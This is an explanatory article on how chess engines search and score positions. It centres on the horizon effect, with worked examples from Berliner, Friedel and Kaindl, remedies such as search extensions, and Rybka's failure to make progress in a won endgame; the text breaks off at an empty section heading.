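# The horizon effect, fortresses and contempt settings: where a chess engine's evaluation and winning come apart

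## How does a chess engine score a position and choose a move?

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a number that rates the position for one side. Engines became better at chess than people long ago. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to its version 18 release notes.

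For most of a game, no program can work out who will win, so the engine scores its possible moves instead and plays the one with the highest score. A higher score nearly always goes with a better chance of winning, but players and programmers have documented positions where it doesn't. Understanding those positions requires knowing how the engine calculates the score.

### The result of a game

A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move ends the attack. The game is drawn by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move but their king is not under attack. If the same position comes up three times with the same player to move, either player may claim a draw by repetition. Either player may also claim a draw under the 50-move rule once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The game also ends in a draw when neither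 side has enough pieces left to give checkmate.

These rules, applied strictly, keep every game finite, so every position has one of three values under perfect play: a White win, a Black win or a draw. Nobody has yet computed that value for the starting position.

A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. In early 2026 Stockfish met a newcomer called Reckless in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running tournament between engines. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23, as Chessdom's *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal* records, which makes 41 + 18 = 59 points out of 100. The same arithmetic applied to probabilities gives the expected score of a single game:

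expected score = P(win) + ½ × P(draw)

In Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64. By the same formula, Stockfish's 59% score against Reckless in that match corresponds to a lead of about 63 points.

### Looking ahead, and having to stop

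An engine chooses a move by looking at what could follow it. The possible continuations form a game tree, in which the current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply is a further branch. One move by one side is called a ply, a word that Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces to Arthur Samuel's early work on machine learning.

Take a search of two plies. White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine scores the four resulting positions from White's side, in units of a pawn. After A the replies lead to +0.3 and +0.5. After B they lead to +4.0 and −1.0. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth +0.3 and B is worth −1.0, and White plays A. The tempting +4.0 has no influence at all, because Black need never allow it. (An engine that averaged the replies would rate B at +1.5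 and A at +0.4, and would walk into the refutation.)

This procedure, called minimax, starts at the far end of the tree and works back to the root, taking the maximum score where the engine is to move and the minimum where the opponent is. The value a move receives this way is its backed-up score. Minimax assumes that both sides play the best moves according to the engine's own scores, so it also assumes that the opponent makes the same mistakes in evaluating positions as the engine does.

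If the search could follow every line to mate or a draw, the backed-up score would be the position's true value. The tree is far too large for that. Marsland gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position, so six plies lead to 35⁶ positions, or roughly 1.8 billion. Real games last much longer than six plies. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), a summary of an earlier TCEC final, reports a median game length of about 79 moves a side. The engine therefore has to stop at some depth, called the search horizon, and score each position there without looking further. This score is called the static evaluation. The simplest version counts only material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen about 9. Better versions add terms for features such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety.

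Stopping at a fixed depth can leave an engine scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply of a line is White's queen capturing a pawn that another pawn protects, a material count shows White a pawn ahead, even though Black can take the queen on the next ply. To avoid scoring such unsettled positions, engines run a quiescence search at the horizon, a narrow extra search that follows mostly captures until the position settles. At each step the side to move may also decline to capture and accept the static evaluation, since otherwise the search would force it into losing exchanges.

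How far the extra search should reach is a matter of judgement. In 1986, Marsland found no theory for deciding which moves belong in it, and noted that the methods of the time coped badly with forks (one piece attacking two at once) and threats of mate. Engines search far deeper now, but they still have to limit the extra search.

### Two designs

Stockfish descends directly from the programs Marsland described. Its search is a refined form of alpha-beta, which gives the same answer as minimax but skips branches that cannot affect it. In the example above, the engine examines B after calculating that A guarantees +0.3. If the first reply it examines is the one worth −1.0, B can be worth no more than −1.0, so the engine can reject B without examining the other reply. If it examined the +4.0 reply first, it would have to examine both, so the order in which it examines moves greatly affects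 how much it has to search.

With *W* moves in every position and a depth of *D* plies, full minimax scores *W*^*D* positions. Marsland cites a proof by Knuth and Moore that alpha-beta needs only about 2 × *W*^(*D*/2) when *D* is even, if the best move is always searched first. For 35 moves and twelve plies, that is 3.7 billion positions instead of 3.4 billion billion. Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware. At that rate, alpha-beta would take about seven seconds and full minimax more than two centuries. Actual engines also cut short lines that only look unpromising, which lets them search deeper but risks missing something.

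The static evaluation at the end of each search line has changed more than the search itself. Until 2020 Stockfish computed this evaluation with formulas that experts had written to express chess concepts. In August of that year the developers added a small neural network, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, to estimate immediately the score that a search would reach. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Its expected score was 0.63, an advantage of about 93 Elo, which is very large for one change. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

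According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the engine Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, was adapted from a program for the board game Go and uses the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero: a large neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. The network learns mainly from games that the engine plays against itself. For each position it produces a value, which estimates how the game will end, and a policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being the best. Version 0.32.0 offers one mode that picks moves by the value alone and another that uses only the policy, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*.

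In normal play the search combines them over many rounds. Each round starts at the root and follows one line down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average value of the positions evaluated so far through that move, *P* is the move's policy probability, *N* counts the visits to the position, *n* counts the visits to the move, and *c* is a weight that the programmers tune. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves along the line. After thousands of rounds the engine plays the move with the most visits.

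This search averages values, so both replies to move B would count at first. But it also chooses Black's moves by what is good for Black, so it visits the reply worth −1.0 more and more often, and B's average falls towards −1.0. Given enough rounds, the two designs tend to agree on such a position. Some lines in Lc0's tree are much longer than others, but each still ends at an estimate.

Both projects are active. *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (VandeVondele, 2026) records the official release of Stockfish 19 on 5 September 2026. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. Lc0's latest numbered release, v0.32.1, dates from November 2025 and consists mostly of bug fixes and small improvements, according to the notes in NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*. In April, Jung (2026) reposted a message in *Lc0 Status Update* in which Lc0's developers hoped for a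 new release "soon".

The designs are also less independent than they look. For version 19, the Stockfish developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Both engines can therefore give a position the same wrong score, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a score is right.

### From pawns to probabilities

Engines have traditionally reported scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 (often printed as +1.00) meant an advantage worth one pawn. The unit is easy to understand but predicts results poorly. As Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* points out, a player who is one pawn down can usually draw and a player who is two down usually loses, but being eleven pawns down instead of ten makes no difference.

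The meaning of a centipawn also changed once a neural network produced the scores. Stockfish had an even chance of beating itself at a score of 113 centipawns in June 2020 and 167 by July 2022, according to a developers' note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022). A user would have seen a larger advantage for the same position, even though the chance of winning had not changed.

Version 15.1 settled the matter by definition. Since then, the Stockfish team explains, +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A forum thread, *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, sets out what the engine's statistical model made of other scores at the time:

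| Score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| +0.50 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 52.7% |
| +1.00 | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| +1.50 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Nearly all of the change in the probability of winning occurs between +0.50 and +1.50. These probabilities describe games that Stockfish plays against itself. At +1.00, the probability is 50%, which means that Stockfish has won half the games from positions with that score. Under perfect play, each of those positions is either a win or a draw.

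Lc0 reached the same convention starting from probabilities, which its network has always used. At first the network predicted a single figure, the expected score. Networks since July 2019 have predicted the probabilities of a win, draw and loss (WDL) separately. In a sample line of output, the engine reports 395, 324 and 281 thousandths. Counting a draw as half a point, the expected score is 0.395 + 0.324/2 = 0.557.

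Separate win, draw and loss probabilities show how likely a draw is, which a single expected score does not. An expected score of 0.5 can mean a certain draw or a wild position that either side may win. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* gives two drawn games from a TCEC final as examples. In one, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Lc0 kept the probability of a draw below one half until move 50. In the other, Lc0 rated the game a dead draw from early on. According to the same source, version 0.30 of Lc0 then added a score on which +1.00 again means a 50% chance of a win for White, which made the two engines' scores directly comparable.

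This rescaling need not affect Stockfish's choice of move. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, a program may transform its scores in any way that preserves the order of the moves. Pure minimax only compares scores to find the larger one, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Lc0's averages, however, do depend on the size of the numbers. In either engine, a distortion that changes the order of the moves can change which move it plays.

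### Where the true result is known

When a position is checkmate, stalemate or a draw by repetition, the search can use the exact result instead of an estimate. Endgame tablebases also provide exact results for positions with few pieces. A draw ordinarily scores zero, but builders can deliberately change that value, which is called contempt.

A tablebase stores the result, under perfect play, of every position with a given small number of pieces. Its builders work backwards from checkmate. They mark all checkmates, then all positions where a player can checkmate in one move, then those where every move leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent, and so on until they find no new positions to mark. The remaining positions are draws. The Syzygy tables, which engines commonly use, cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. They also account for the 50-move rule,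 and a win is labeled "cursed" if it takes so long that the rule makes it a draw. In the TCEC final of Season 27, the tournament stopped 34% of the games because a Syzygy table showed the result, 19% ended in mate, and 44% ended under the tournament's own draw rule.

With more than seven pieces on the board and no forced finish within reach, the engine has only its score to guide its choice of move. The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of the result its builders want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. An observer can tell whether an engine is following the score or the result only from positions where the best-scoring move differs from the winning move.

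## How does an engine come to push a loss beyond its search depth?

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had taken up computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic account of such positions. He wanted to know why chess programs had hardly improved since 1968. The best of them searched about five plies and played slightly worse than the median tournament player. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) partly blamed the horizon effect, his name for evaluation errors that arise because the static evaluation interacts with the rules for ending the search.

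Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives a fuller account. It starts from the fact that a program computes every term of its static evaluation at the point where the search stops, so anything the evaluation cannot detect at that point has no effect on the program's assessment.

A quiescence search keeps the program from stopping in the middle of an exchange. The program examines every legal move up to the horizon, but only captures, and sometimes a few other moves, beyond it. If White can order the moves so that an unpleasant event other than a capture falls past the horizon, the score improves even though the position does not.

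Berliner lists earlier reports of this effect going back to Christopher Strachey in 1952, though he thought that nobody had yet named the whole phenomenon or sorted out its causes. But Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes a programmer at a 1971 panel who used an informal name, the "Ostrich Effect", for what seems to have been the same thing in fixed-depth searches.

### A bishop with nowhere to go

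Berliner's main example uses chess notation. The letters a to h name the columns, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counted from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, and three dots before a move show that Black makes it. For example, "1.Bb3 c4" means that White moves a bishop to b3 and Black replies by moving a pawn to c4.

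A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then another black pawn advances from c5 to c4 and attacks it again, leaving it no retreat. Frederic Friedel, who later co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, retold the example in a German magazine in 1983. In the English version, *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) remarks that any human player can see immediately that Black will win the bishop.

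The program in the example searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search of captures only. Suppose that it counts a bishop as 3½ pawns, a knight as 3¼ and a rook as 5. (These values are only for illustration, but they are typical of the period.)

The program first tries 1.Bb3. Black replies 1...c4, and White has one ply left in the search. If White plays 2.Bxc4, White is a pawn ahead, but the quiescence search finds 2...bxc4, and White has lost a bishop for a pawn, a net loss of 2½. If White plays something unrelated instead, the quiescence search finds 2...cxb3. Either way, the program correctly scores 1.Bb3 as losing the bishop.

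The engine then searches 1.e5, which attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop with 1...bxa4, White takes the knight with 2.exf6 and material is roughly level. Black does better to take the pawn with 1...dxe5, and White plays 2.Bb3. That is the third ply, so the regular search ends.

| | White retreats at once | White pushes the e-pawn first |
|---|---|---|
| Ply 1 | Bb3 | e5 |
| Ply 2 | ...c4 | ...dxe5 |
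| Ply 3 | Bxc4 | Bb3 |
| Quiescence search | ...bxc4 | no capture wins the bishop |
| Score for White | −2½ | −1 |

Black's strong move is ...c4 in both columns. In the first column it falls on ply 2, where the program examines every legal move. In the second it would fall on ply 4, where the program examines only captures, so it misses this pawn advance. The score for the second line therefore includes a bishop that White is about to lose. The program plays 1.e5 because losing a pawn appears better than losing a bishop.

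After 1...dxe5 the program searches again, with its horizon now two plies further on. The regular search now includes 2.Bb3 c4, so the loss of the bishop is back in the score. But the capture on e5 also lets White's rook take a black bishop on d7. The program finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which puts ...c4 on the fourth ply again. White gives up a rook for a bishop, which players call losing the exchange. By the values above, that loses 1½ pawns, which is still less than 2½, and Berliner has no doubt that the program would play 2.Rxd7 next.

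Then Black plays ...c4 anyway. White has lost a pawn, the exchange, and finally the bishop for a pawn, a total of 1 + 1½ + 2½ = 5. White would have lost 2½ by giving up the bishop on the first move.

Every step here is correct by the program's own scores. Let *L* be the cost of the loss that White cannot avoid, and *d* the cost of a move that delays it past the horizon. The line with the delay scores −*d* and the others score −*L*, so the program delays whenever *d* is smaller than *L*. On its next turn it makes the same comparison again. The earlier sacrifice has no influence on it, because White is already down that material in every line the new search examines. After *n* delays the loss arrives and the total is

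*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ + *L*.

Each *d* is smaller than *L*, but nothing in the procedure limits their sum, which grows until the program runs out of delaying moves or the loss happens. Berliner reports seeing programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

### What makes a good delaying move

A delay works only if the opponent has to answer it, or at least loses something by not answering. In Berliner's position 1.e5 qualifies because it attacks a knight. Robert Hyatt, co-author of the former computer world champion Cray Blitz, gives a more general rule. Hyatt (2006), in *Re: What is horizon effect?*, names checks and captures as the two most common delaying moves. If Black has trapped White's queen but White can give check, Black must deal with the check before taking the queen. Enough checks in a row use up the whole search, and the capture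 of the queen never appears in it. (For this reason, engines usually search a ply deeper after a check.)

Each delay takes one move and one reply, so it pushes the loss back by two plies. Pushing the loss beyond a deeper search therefore takes a longer chain of delays, and the program will play the chain if its moves give up less in total than the loss would. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an example with four delays in a row, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl.

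White's bishop stands on a1 and attacks Black's queen on g7 along the long diagonal. Black's king is on h8, directly behind the queen, so the queen cannot leave the diagonal. The best Black can get for it is the bishop. However, Black has four pawns that can each step onto the diagonal and block the bishop's path:

1...b2 2.Bxb2 c3 3.Bxc3 d4 4.Bxd4 e5 5.Bxe5

This line is eight plies long. At the end, the bishop attacks the queen as it did at the start, but it is Black's turn. Black can decline to capture in the quiescence search, so the static evaluation still counts the queen in full. With the queen worth 9 pawns, the line appears to lose four pawns for Black, while giving up the queen for the bishop loses 5½. Marsland writes that an eight-ply search might still treat the queen as saved in exchange for the four pawns. He adds that a quiescence search with more knowledge makes such errors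 less visible, but that every program of the time made them.

### Gains that come too early

The program plays moves that put off an event it cannot prevent, because one beyond its search depth does not lower the score. Berliner calls this the negative horizon effect.

In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain too early, in a poorer form than it could have had later, or times its moves so that a gain it cannot keep is on the board when the search stops. Berliner's first definitions of the negative and positive effects overlap a little, since both mention making the unachievable look achievable. His later discussion distinguishes them more simply, by whether the event is bad or good for the program.

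In one of his three examples of the positive effect, White wants a knight on e5, in the middle of the board, but Black can drive it away as soon as it arrives. If White moves it there at once, a five-ply search finds Black's reply and the advantage is gone. So the program chooses a line that first exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, then moves the knight to e5 on the fifth ply. No capture there changes anything, so the static evaluation gives White full credit for the knight. The next search reaches two plies further and finds that the knight has to retreat, but White has already exchanged the pawns and cannot undo it.

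In another example, White can open a column for a rook by exchanging pawns. Black cannot prevent the exchange at any point, so White should place the rook on the column first. A three-ply search gives a higher score to exchanging at once and moving the rook on the third ply, because the rook then controls an open column when the position is evaluated. Black then brings a rook to the same column, which removes most of White's advantage. If White moves the rook first, Black's answering rook move falls within the three plies, so the correct plan scores lower.

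The clearest case involves a pawn close to promotion, or reaching the last row and becoming a queen. White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn on d6, and Black has a knight that can stop the pawn. With a search of three plies, the program finds 1.d7. Black has to reply 1...Nxd7 to stop the pawn from becoming a queen, and White recaptures with 2.Nxd7. White has won a knight for a pawn, but now has to give checkmate with only a bishop and a knight. This is nearly always possible, but it is one of the hardest basic endings.

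White had a much better plan. The bishop can go to e5 and then to d4, and Black cannot prevent it. The pawn then gets through, and Black can no longer give up the knight for it. This takes two bishop moves and two pawn moves, so the new queen appears on the seventh ply at the earliest, far beyond a three-ply search. The program therefore counts a gain of 2¼ pawns for 1.d7 and none for the bishop move.

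Berliner attributes this error to the program's lack of knowledge that a gain it has found may also be available later in a better form. He thinks even a five-ply search could be excused for missing the right plan, but suggests that knowledge that White can attack the black knight might have been enough. The program maximises whatever its evaluation detects within the horizon, so it often takes an immediate gain from a good position before the position has had time to improve.

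### When the delay changes the result

In Berliner's examples, the program loses material or squanders an advantage, but this need not change the result. If White is already lost without the bishop, losing the exchange as well lowers the score, but the position was lost anyway. In the promotion example, White is winning before 1.d7 and still winning afterwards, though with more work to do. Stronger evidence comes from positions where the correct move wins and the delaying move does not.

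Friedel used several such positions in 1983 to test the chess computers then on sale. In one of them Black is about to lose a rook and should let it go, because the black pawns then win the game. Modern engines confirm this: they find a forced mate in 14 moves after 1...f5 and in 15 after 1...e5. According to Friedel, many programs of the time continued like this instead:

1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3

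The pattern is the same as in Kaindl's position. Each pawn advances onto the bishop's diagonal, and the bishop takes it. Black has given up four pawns to keep a rook, which is usually counted as worth five. But those pawns would have won the game, and without them the position is a draw. The engine makes this mistake because its search stops before the rook falls and its static evaluation counts a pawn as one point even when the result depends on it.

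Friedel's position proves that the horizon effect could turn a win into a draw, but it gives little evidence of how often this happened in ordinary games. He mentions in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* that he devised the position himself, and he does not say which programs failed the test.

Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, describes another of his tests, in which the programs did even worse. White plays 1.a4, intending to promote this pawn. Black can ignore it, bring the king forward with 1...Kf2 and 2...Ke3, and win with pawns that are further advanced. A number of programs in 1983 instead played to delay the a-pawn by pushing one pawn after another to a square where White's bishop could take it, first f5 and then g6, e4, d3 and c2. The sixth pawn promoted to a queen on b1 with check, and the bishop took that too.

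White uses a move on each capture, which delays the a-pawn's promotion for as long as the captures last and leaves the pawn still on a4 at the end. But Black, who had a won game, now has nothing left to win with, and White can force mate in eleven moves.

### Provoking the error

Friedel also showed that a human who understood the mechanism could deliberately induce the error. In his example, White's king on g2 can take a black knight on h1, but doing so loses because Black replies 1...Ke5, brings the king to d4 and wins with the pawns. White cannot save the position against correct play, but Friedel found a way to save it against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of 1983, on its level 3.

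He played 1.Kf3, moving his king away from the knight. The computer first considered 1...Ke5, which still wins easily, but its search found that White's king could return to g2 and capture the knight. It played 1...c4 instead, a pawn sacrifice that pushed the capture beyond its horizon. After 2.Bxc4 the computer did play 2...Ke5. According to Friedel, this move prepared an attack on the bishop, which again seemed to keep the knight safe, and it happened to be the winning move too. White therefore had to induce a second error, with 3.Bg8. The computer replied 3...b3, which gave up another pawn to delay the loss of the knight, and after 4.Bxb3 the game was a draw.

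The computer began each search from the current position, so it made no difference that White had just declined to take the knight. A human opponent would surely have wondered why.

Friedel explains that the odd-looking retreat was necessary because, if the king had stayed on g2, the computer would have found too soon that it was going to lose the knight anyway. It would then have ignored the knight and won the game. Minimax chooses a move by comparing scores, so a loss that occurs in every line lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect the choice. A loss too deep to appear in any line doesn't affect it either. The horizon effect requires a loss that the search finds in some lines but not in others, and Friedel moved the loss of the knight into that range by stepping his king back one square.

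The same mechanism can produce a good move by accident. Friedel gave one of the best table-top computers of 1983 a 1922 problem by Leonid Kubbel in which Black's a-pawn seems certain to promote. White wins only by sacrificing a knight with 1.Nc6 and then playing quiet moves that lead to checkmate on the eleventh ply, just after the black pawn becomes a queen. The computer considered other moves for an hour and a half and then switched to 1.Nc6.

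Friedel was impressed, because machines of that time could not search eleven plies. His reader Timm Deeg then tried the computer on versions of the problem with White's king and knight on other squares, and showed that it had not found the mate. It had chosen the sacrifice because capturing the knight costs Black a move, which pushed the promotion of the a-pawn past the horizon. When Friedel let it run for a whole night, it went back to 1.Kb5, which loses.

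## Does searching deeper close the gap?

Searching deeper usually helps. Several studies found a strong positive correlation between search depth and quality of play, according to *Research Re* (2024), a work on minimax algorithms. But when Friedel's computer searched all night, it gave up the only winning move, which it had found for the wrong reason. Berliner also estimated that searching two plies deeper took about 20 times as long, so programmers looked for ways to search further only in the lines that needed it.

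### Extra depth for selected lines

Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack, which played in human tournaments in the late 1960s, used an early remedy. Whenever its search found a new best line, it extended that line by two plies to check that the advantage lasted. In the trapped-bishop example, the line 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 scores −1 after three plies. Two more plies include Black's reply ...c4, and the score drops to −3½ because White loses the pawn and a net 2½ on the bishop. Losing the bishop immediately scores −2½, which is better, so the program no longer pushes the pawn.

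Berliner agreed that the extension works in this position, but called it "only a stop-gap measure". In two plies the opponent can make only one quiet threatening move. If a threat takes two quiet moves, the second is still beyond the extended horizon. He thought programmers seldom noticed this because their programs were too weak for two-move threats to be their main problem. He printed a position for doubters to try on their own programs.

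Another remedy is to include more kinds of moves in the quiescence search. If it included pawn moves that attack trapped pieces, it would find ...c4 wherever the regular search stopped. Marsland would ideally add some checks and pawn moves close to promotion, but notes that programs often examined these only in simple endgames. Searching the extra moves can take too much computation. Captures eventually run out because each one removes a piece, but checks and quiet threats can continue for a very long time.

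Mac Hack also searched beyond its usual six plies if pieces were still under attack at that point. In a note quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Lawrence Krakauer mentions the drawback that the program then had to compare scores from different depths.

Engines can also leave forced replies out of the ply count. A player in check has few legal moves, so searching the reply without counting it adds little work. The check and its reply still use up one ply of the search, but not two. A recapture extension does the same for a move that takes back a piece, since the player often has no good alternative.

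The engine programmer H. G. Muller worked through an example in a 2015 forum thread, *'Analogy grafting' and the horizon effect*. White threatens checkmate with Rf8, but it is Black's turn, and Black has two rooks that can give check. A two-ply search that does not count replies to check toward its depth examines 1...Rg1+ 2.Ka2 and then a quiet Black move. Only the quiescence search is left after that, and it misses White's mating move because the move isn't a capture. The search therefore scores the check as a successful defence.

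Muller wanted the engine to detect such checks. After 1...Rg1+ 2.Ka2 the position is the same as before except that two pieces stand elsewhere, and the engine has already stored the result that White mates in one. It could apply that result to the new position as well. This works if Black next moves the king or a pawn. If Black moves the checking rook again, the stored result no longer matches and the engine misses the mate once more. Muller suggested a way to keep the match up to date, but his example also shows a deeper problem. The checks actually win:

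1...Rg1+ 2.Ka2 Rh2+ 3.Ka3 Rg3+ 4.Ka4 Rh4+ 5.Ka5 Rg5 mate

Without Black's pawn on d6, White's king could escape the checks by reaching c7, so the checks would achieve nothing. With the pawn there, an engine that dismissed the checks as delays would miss a forced win. Muller saw no way to tell the two cases apart without searching the checks to the end.

Singular extensions can apply to any type of move. If one move scores much better than all its alternatives, the engine searches that move more deeply, because the value of the line depends heavily on it. To find out whether a move is singular, the engine has to search the alternatives and check whether any scores within a set margin of it.

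According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, the idea of singular extensions grew out of a game that the program Bebe lost. Neither program's scores showed who was winning until they had played through a long forced line. In such a line, one side often has only one good move, so singular extensions search it much more deeply.

Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced the method in ChipTest, which had won the North American computer championship the year before. They argued that the extensions were the main reason for its success, though many people credited its speed.

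Later reports were less enthusiastic. Hyatt tried the full method and found no Elo gain, although his test games were fairly fast. He adds in the forum thread *ELO value of TTSE?* that Hsu and Campbell told him the gain was much more modest than they had first estimated. A participant in a newsgroup discussion, Hyatt and Moreland (1998), cites a 1990 finding by Anantharaman that the method gave no net gain, because the extra search needed to detect singular moves cancelled out the benefit. The participant had the impression that several leading commercial programs used it anyway.

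### Berliner's forecast

Berliner argued that searching to a greater fixed depth could not cure the horizon effect. A program with a fixed limit stops there even if the position is unsettled, and moving the limit only changes which positions it misjudges. He wanted the search to stop only when every term in the evaluation was quiet, meaning that neither player could force a noticeable change in it without a compensating change elsewhere. If the evaluation penalised a bishop shut in by its own pawns, for example, the program would have to check whether the bishop could get out. Berliner accepted that some practical limit on depth or time would remain, but expected the resulting errors to be orders of magnitude smaller.

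He also thought that programs needed to search far deeper than they could. In his experience, a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. As one example, he gives a 19-ply combination that a former world champion started with a queen sacrifice while playing 20 opponents at once. At a factor of 20 for every two plies, deepening the search from five plies to 14 multiplies the work by 20^4.5, or about 700,000.

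Berliner therefore wanted programs to search far fewer positions and analyse each one much more thoroughly. A program that examined only 5,000 positions and had to reach 14 plies could follow fewer than 1.9 moves per position on average. He wrote that programs relying on exponentially growing searches to discover what was happening "will never attain the Master level of play". His own program, CAPS-II, often searched to ten plies and solved many tactical problems, but it did not play a complete game well.

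The forecast failed within a decade. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, Cray Blitz was the first program to earn a master rating, in 1981, and Belle followed soon afterwards. When Belle earned a US master rating in 1983, its builders received $5,000 from a prize fund that, as Marsland notes, Berliner himself administered.

Belle used special hardware to search deeply. In the play-off for the 1980 computer world championship, it convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that considered only selected moves. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. Cray Blitz also started as a selective program. Its programmers abandoned this approach when they got a faster computer, because discarding moves early had often saved too little time to justify the risk.

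Berliner later directed the construction of HiTech, a machine with special hardware for generating moves. It beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a 1988 match, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Berliner, Hans oral history* (2005), it was the first computer with a rating above 2400.

These results refute the claim that the horizon effect would keep such programs below master strength, but not his argument that shifting the horizon cannot remove the effect. A program can occasionally make the error and still beat masters, provided the error rarely decides a game. Greater depth makes the error rarer, since hiding the same loss takes a longer chain of delaying moves. But a deeper search also detects losses that were previously out of range in every line, and the program will be able to push some of those past the new horizon with delaying moves.

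Programmers have disagreed about how much to rely on depth. In 1998 Hyatt said little could be done about the horizon effect except to get faster. Amir Ban, co-author of the engine Junior, replied that a program's exposure to horizon errors usually limits its strength more than its search depth does. He considered searching every line deeper a poor way to reduce the damage. By 2006 Hyatt was recommending extensions as one way to reduce the effect, though he still thought it could not be eliminated.

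Modern engines such as Stockfish search unpromising moves less deeply, so a reported depth of 30 plies does not mean that the engine has examined every line to 30 plies. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, these engines often use the old extension rules to decide which moves to exempt from this reduction. If the move that exposes a delay is a quiet pawn advance like ...c4, and the engine examines it late and at reduced depth, the search may stop before the loss appears. Engines guard against this by searching a move again at greater depth if the reduced search gives it a surprisingly good score, but this does not help when the reduced search misses what makes the move good.

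Stockfish still ends each line it searches with an estimate unless it reaches an exact result, so it can still make horizon errors. Finding out how often current versions make them would require testing.

### A won endgame without progress

More search can also make play worse without any horizon error. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes an example. Rybka 2.1c, a version of the highest-rated program of 2006, had to play the endgame of king and rook against a lone king without tablebases and with a limited search depth. Beginners learn to win this endgame, and with perfect play it never takes more than 16 moves.

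At search depths of four plies or more, Rybka gave every winning position in this endgame the same score, 4.92. It then played 100 games from positions where White could force mate in 16 moves, against a defender that used tablebases to resist as long as possible. With a ten-ply search, Rybka failed to give mate within 50 moves in 19 games. The games it won took 32 moves on average, twice as many as necessary. At 12 plies it still failed to win several games.

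With a two-ply search, too shallow for the constant score to appear, Rybka won every game and needed considerably fewer moves on average. But these games started from randomly chosen positions. Mate in 16 is the longest win in this endgame, so many of the random positions were probably easier, and the comparison may overstate how much the deeper search hurt.

The scores are better evidence of the cause. They rose on average during the two-ply games, but in the deeper searches they stayed at 4.92 until a forced mate came within range. Guid and Bratko add that later versions of Rybka no longer had the fault, which suggests a defect in one program rather than a general property of deep search.

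A score of 4.92 correctly indicates that White is winning, but it doesn't help White choose a move. Suppose White has 15 moves that keep the win, one leading to mate in 10 and the others to mate in 14 or 15. If all 15 have the same score, minimax ranks them equally, and the program plays whichever move its tie-breaking rule selects. It faces the same choice on the next turn, and it can preserve the win on every move without getting closer to mate.

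Rybka's search accounted for the 50-move rule, but this didn't always prevent a draw from a winning position. A ten-ply search looks five moves ahead for each side, so it reaches the draw only when about five moves remain. In this endgame White has no pawn to move and nothing to capture, so it cannot restart the count. If mate is not already close by then, White cannot force it before the draw.

To make progress, an engine needs a score that rises as the win gets closer. If the search can reach mate, the score does this because engines score faster mates higher. Until then, the evaluation has to reward intermediate steps, such as driving the enemy king towards the edge of the board. An evaluation limited to "won", "drawn" or "lost" would not guide the engine towards the win, even if it were perfectly accurate.

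Berliner had described a related failure in 1974. In one of his endgame positions, the programs of the time would move the king to e3, the most central square within reach, because their evaluation rewarded central kings. On the next turn they could not raise the score any further and would move the king back to d2 or f3. The winning plan was to bring the king through a3 to attack Black's pawns, but the first moves of that plan did not improve the score.

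### Game-tree pathology

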